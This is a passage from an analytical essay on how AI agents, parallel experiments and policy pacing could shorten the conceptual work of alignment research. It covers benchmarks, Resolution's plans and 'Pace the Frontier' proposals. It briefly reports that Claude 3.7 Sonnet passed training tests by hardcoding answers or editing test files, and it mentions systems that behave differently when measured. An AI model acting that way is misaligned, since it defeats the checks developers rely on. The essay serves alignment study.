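An engineer who tests AI systems that operate in the physical world thinks the paper overstates the size of the unsupervisable part. Such testers list the situations that matter, measure how many they have covered, and search systematically for any they left out. This replaces part of a vague overall judgement with a number. The engineer concedes that this approach doesn't help with combining correlated evidence, and that the hardest cases are when a system behaves differently because someone is measuring it.

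## Using the extra capacity to shorten the conceptual part

The serial part of a job can sometimes be shortened, although Amdahl's and Gustafson's formulas both treat it as given. Sandia's engineers cut the time for loading data from over an hour to under a minute by having the processors pass it along. The strongest argument for running far more alignment experiments is that doing so might help researchers shorten the conceptual work too. Experiments could show them which ideas to drop, and agents could take over some of the thinking. If neither is quick enough, companies and governments could slow AI development to leave more time.

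### Experiments that change the concepts

Some of what looks like conceptual work is time spent waiting for experiments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team needs six rounds to reach a usable definition of deception, and each round takes a month of thinking and two months of experiments to find out where the latest definition fails. An outsider might easily call all 18 months conceptual work. If agents cut each round's experiments to a day, the process takes a little over six months. If the team also tests four definitions per round instead of one, and so needs only three rounds, it takes about three months.

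The experiments have to be able to show that a definition is wrong, and in a few cases an observation did change what alignment researchers believed. One case concerns the distinction between outer alignment (training a model on the right objective) and inner alignment (getting the model to adopt that objective). Some people expected that developers would soon have reward models, which score another model's answers during training, that could understand human values, so they saw inner alignment as the real challenge. Then Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests during training by writing the expected answers into its code or changing the test files. Jesse Hoogland, who later helped found the alignment nonprofit Resolution, took this as evidence against that view. He expected old failures to return as developers relied more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding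 it.

This is a modest example. A set of programming tests is a much cruder reward than a model that understands human values, so the cheating reopened the question without settling it. The cheating also turned up in ordinary training, so finding it didn't require thousands of agents.

Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders is a clearer case. A rising reconstruction score gave the team little reason to doubt the technique. They began to doubt it when their prediction about classifiers and unfamiliar data mostly failed, and they then changed how they chose their goals.

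The objection to relying on experiments is that data gathered under a wrong framing may never correct it. If Cammarata is right about neurons, interpretability researchers had this problem for years. More measurements of the older networks would have supported the mistaken conclusion, and researchers got a different result only from networks with a better architecture.

A team that wants to use experiments to correct its concepts should therefore spend some of its capacity on varying things that are unimportant according to its theory, such as the architecture or the training data. When Kirgis and colleagues gave agents open-ended questions, the agents never fundamentally changed course, so agents may not vary these things unless asked. But requiring it is cheap, since a tenth of the agents' time in the April study of weak supervision would have cost about $1,800.

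### How many researchers a problem can absorb

Large numbers of agents might also do the conceptual work themselves. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, models how much large numbers help. The paper is about technological research in general, especially research on AI.

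Standard growth models allow for diminishing returns, so that doubling the researchers need not double the rate of progress. But they assume that with enough researchers, progress can be as fast as anyone likes. Trammell finds this implausible. However many of today's engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds. He therefore adds a second quantity, "parallelization technology", which covers whatever lets researchers divide their work, do the parts at the same time and put the results back together. The scarcer of the two sets the limit:

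effective research = min(research inputs, parallelization technology)

This is the production function with σ = 0, except that the ability to divide work takes the place of conceptual work. If a company has a thousand agents but can divide its problem among only fifty, the other 950 add nothing. Finding a way to divide it among a hundred would double the company's effective research, but adding another thousand agents would not change it.

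Trammell thinks researchers have usually been the scarcer input in the past, which is why economists could leave the other one out. Automation could reverse this, and he distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the standard models' predictions still hold, including any explosion in progress.
- If it improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than research inputs, progress still explodes, but later.
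- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

The third case would be partly good news for alignment, since AI companies would hit the same kind of ceiling and the deadline would come later. It would be bad if capabilities research, where a clear score makes work easier to divide, had a high ceiling and alignment research had a low one.

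Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has a ceiling. First, experiments have serial depth, because many of the computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but only technological advances, such as faster chips, shorten each run. Second, researchers have to coordinate by making plans that don't overlap, learning from one another's results and combining them. Agents have an advantage in coordination because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and records. Trammell expects this could produce a large one-off jump in how many can work together.

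Their similarity is also a handicap. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. The April team that concentrated on a few families of methods had the same problem on a small scale. He expects developers will eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. Individual agents may also develop better research judgement, which would speed up reasoning that can't be divided among several agents.

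Nobody knows where the ceiling is, and Trammell says researchers have barely studied it. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. At some size, extra agents will mostly duplicate work or add coordination overhead. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show whether they raise that limit.

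The test has to distinguish progress lost to working in parallel from progress lost because improvements get harder to find. A team of 90 agents may slow down only because it has used up the easy ideas. One solution is to compare 90 agents working for a day with nine working for ten days. Both teams do 90 agent-days of work, so if the smaller team gets further, the difference is roughly how much progress is lost by doing the work all at once.

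The April study would be a good setting for this, because it used nine agents throughout and its server can score any number of teams. The answer would apply only to problems with a score, though. On a question such as what counts as deception, it would be much harder to tell whether the ninetieth agent had contributed anything.

### Dividing theory among people and agents

Soares thinks pure theory is the hardest work to divide among researchers, but some researchers are now working on the assumption that he is wrong. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) described how the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute breaks a broad claim that a system is safe into smaller problems. People can work on these in parallel and check the solutions with proofs and experiments.

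Pfau and several colleagues have since founded Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how networks learn. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to automate heavily. A handful of directors will each run a research area with substantial autonomy, and the founders expect partial results in one area to fill gaps in another. For example, game theorists might prove that a debate between two AIs is safe once both play their best strategies. That proof helps only if training actually produces those strategies, and learning theorists would study whether it does.

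The founders also want ideas to move between areas faster. If separate organisations share ideas every six months and superintelligence is three years away, there is time for six exchanges. Weekly conversations would allow about 150. More frequent exchanges shorten the serial part without dividing up any one piece of thinking, because people spend less time waiting for the ideas they need to take the next step.

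Resolution's other idea is to use theory and experiment as two filters for false progress. If each filter lets through one false result in five and their mistakes are independent, a false result has a 1 in 25 chance of passing both. But if the proof and the experiment use the same bad definition of honesty, the second filter may catch nothing that the first one missed. The founders acknowledge that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models are worse than the best human researchers at knowing which theorems to prove. They aren't confident that automation will work in time.

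Resolution has $108 million to start with and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The money is for making progress on alignment or finding obstacles that show why it is hard. No results yet show whether leading theorists' efforts combine better when they work in the same organisation.

### Evidence from AI mathematics

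In 2026, an AI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The founders of Resolution call the result a dramatic example of recent progress by frontier models, and say the system ran autonomously on a large set of well-defined problems.

This counts against the view that deep theory has to take decades. Soares drew his examples of slow, serial work from mathematics and physics, and here a model disproved a conjecture that had been open for about 80 years. But he had in mind rebuilding a field, which is a much bigger job than disproving one conjecture. Programming-language research, where software can check each step of a proof, has also sped up. Ilya Sergey, who builds tools for proving that programs are correct, wrote in August 2026 that AI lets individual researchers do in weeks what used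 to take months.

But mathematicians had known exactly what they wanted to prove or disprove since 1946. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) defines a conceptual question as one with no accessible right answer and no widely accepted method for settling it, but on which people can still make progress by argument. The paper's example of a non-conceptual question is whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is true, since mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. Whether a definition of deception captures what matters is a conceptual question, and no proof can settle it. Even a correct theorem about a safe training method applies to a real system only as far as its assumptions describe that system, so Resolution wants to test its proofs by experiment.

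Faster proofs could still help with definitions indirectly. A theorist who once spent a year working out the consequences of one definition might now do the same for ten definitions in a month. Some would turn out to allow obviously dishonest models or rule out every useful model, and the theorist could drop those definitions. Someone still has to think of the definitions and recognise a bad consequence, but each attempt takes much less calendar time.

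### Tests of AI on conceptual questions

Cooper and colleagues work around the missing right answers by rating arguments instead of conclusions. People who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true often agree on whether a particular objection to it is any good.

One example is an argument that claims to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Three experts gave overall scores between 0.95 and 1 out of 1 to the objection that the second premise contains a hidden moral claim, since it implies that Aunt Dahlia is right about what people ought to do. They gave 0, 0 and 0.05 to the objection that the first premise already contains an "ought", because that premise only reports what somebody believes. Claude Opus 4 mistakenly rated the strength of this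 second objection at 0.9.

Newer models do much better. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) combines three tests into a score on which random guessing gets 0. Ratings of arguments like these count for 60 percent of the score. Another 20 percent measures consistency, for instance whether a model ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The last 20 percent comes from multiple-choice questions in decision theory, many of them about an agent that interacts with copies of itself.

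Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 73.6. Human ratings are noisy, so the researchers put the practical ceiling at about 91. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expect models to approach the ceiling for rating arguments about a year after the study. Claude Fable 5 already answers 98 percent of the decision-theory questions correctly.

If that trend continues, agents may soon be able to sort good arguments from bad ones about as well as the people who made the test. That would help a team with thousands of AI-written arguments to read. But one researcher rated nearly all the arguments, so a high score partly reflects agreement with her. The index also doesn't yet measure whether a model can produce a good new argument.

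Models do much worse at judging which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, and turned the clearest preferences into 92 pairs. The models had to pick the proposal in each pair that the researcher preferred. Fable 5 got 60 percent right, narrowly better than guessing. No other model clearly beat chance, including Opus 5, which did best on conceptual arguments. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human expert would get 77 percent.

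The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 solved 88 percent of the benchmark's hardest tier, on which Opus 4.5 had scored below 10 percent. On research proposals, however, both models are within about ten points of chance (50 percent).

Part of the reason may be that there was little shared taste to learn. Before discussion, the human researchers agreed with one another 53 percent of the time, counting all preferences regardless of confidence. Agreement rose to 68 percent after they talked in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements made with strong confidence. Requiring a bigger difference in scores raised it further. With only 92 pairs, a model's score also has a margin of error of about ten points. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could sometimes have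 been right.

Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Developers can probably fix this, since removing the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

### Buying calendar time

Agents may become good at conceptual work too late. Carlsmith worries that AI could speed up capabilities research before it speeds up the rest of science, which would use up the time that alignment needs. In that case, the remaining option is to slow capabilities down.

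On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories worried that automation would accelerate progress while competition kept any one company from slowing down.

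Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted mechanisms for later use, not a slowdown that summer. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he quotes one signatory who had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than the current one.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies be required to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The aim is to stop companies from letting each model build the next without human understanding. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible, and he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

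Anthropic will try a 14-day delay itself, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. The commitment covers only research aimed at improving capabilities. Anthropic could therefore run its AARs on the new model immediately while its capabilities researchers waited, giving alignment research a short head start with better tools. Someone would have to enforce the boundary between the two kinds of research, because some work, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, advances both.

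A 90-day wait delays dangerous AI by less than 90 days per model, since the company can keep using its previous one. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that the 60-to-90-day rule, if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic also postponed a large training run by six weeks, which adds only two or three days of delay in Lifland's model. He stresses that these figures are very uncertain.

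Lifland likes the idea of a waiting period but wants a longer one. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping with safety research. The United States doesn't have that long a lead over China, so he wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international agreement.

Estimates of the serial time needed for alignment differ by a factor of thousands. The table compares the two waits with some of the times mentioned earlier.

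| Work | Time needed | Share covered by 14 days | Share covered by 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty rounds of two-hour training | 40 hours | All | All |
| Thirty rounds with three days of observation each | 90 days | 16% | All |
| Watching a deployed model for a year | 1 year | 4% | 25% |
| One long chunk in Soares's toy model | 25 years | 0.2% | 1% |

So a 90-day wait would be a real help to people who test each new model for failures that take days to appear, while 14 days would allow them only four rounds of testing. Both waits are far too short for the theory Soares has in mind, because each of his long chunks of work would take two and a half years even if AI made it ten times faster.

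In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) harshly criticizes the 14 days. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. If six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic, the waiting would total 84 days.

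Other critics question the person making the offer, or his premises. After Amodei's first essay on pacing in September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that the industry shouldn't police itself and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. If Amodei is right, alignment mostly means doing known things well, and a few months per model may be enough. If not, the wait would have to last until someone comes up with new ideas.

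### Signs that the conceptual part is shrinking

A team could do all of this and produce a lot of work without becoming any less confused. It needs signs of conceptual progress that don't increase just because it runs more experiments.

It is easier to recognise when evidence has ended a dispute if both sides write down beforehand what would change their minds. Hoogland's example would have been more convincing if the people who thought reward models would soon be good enough had said in advance how much cheating would count against their view.

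Another is that researchers abandon a concept and can name the observation that ruled it out. The failed prediction about classifiers meets this standard. A proof that an approach can't work also counts, because nobody has to spend more time on that approach. Giving up on a goal because it proved difficult doesn't count, since the question is still open.

Predictions made in advance are probably the best sign, provided that rival theories predict different things. Suppose one theory gives a 90 percent chance that a fix for deception survives further training, a rival gives 30 percent, and a team considers the theories equally likely. If the fix survives, the odds become 3 to 1 in favour of the first theory. If it fails, they become 7 to 1 in favour of the second. If both theories give the same 80 percent chance, the experiment doesn't change the odds, even if it is repeated a thousand times.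 Agents could help a lot by working out what each theory predicts for hundreds of possible experiments, so that the team can run the ones on which the theories disagree most.

Researchers could also repeat the exercise behind TASTE every year. If their agreement before discussion rose well above 53 percent, they might be developing a shared understanding of which questions matter. They might also all be taking advice from the same model, so it would be worth asking them for their reasons.

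The last sign is that new problems need fewer human decisions. If a team made 20 judgements to design its first honesty test and learned something general about honesty, it should need fewer to design a test for the next kind of dishonesty. If the test for the tenth kind still takes 20, the conceptual work is growing in proportion to the number of tests.
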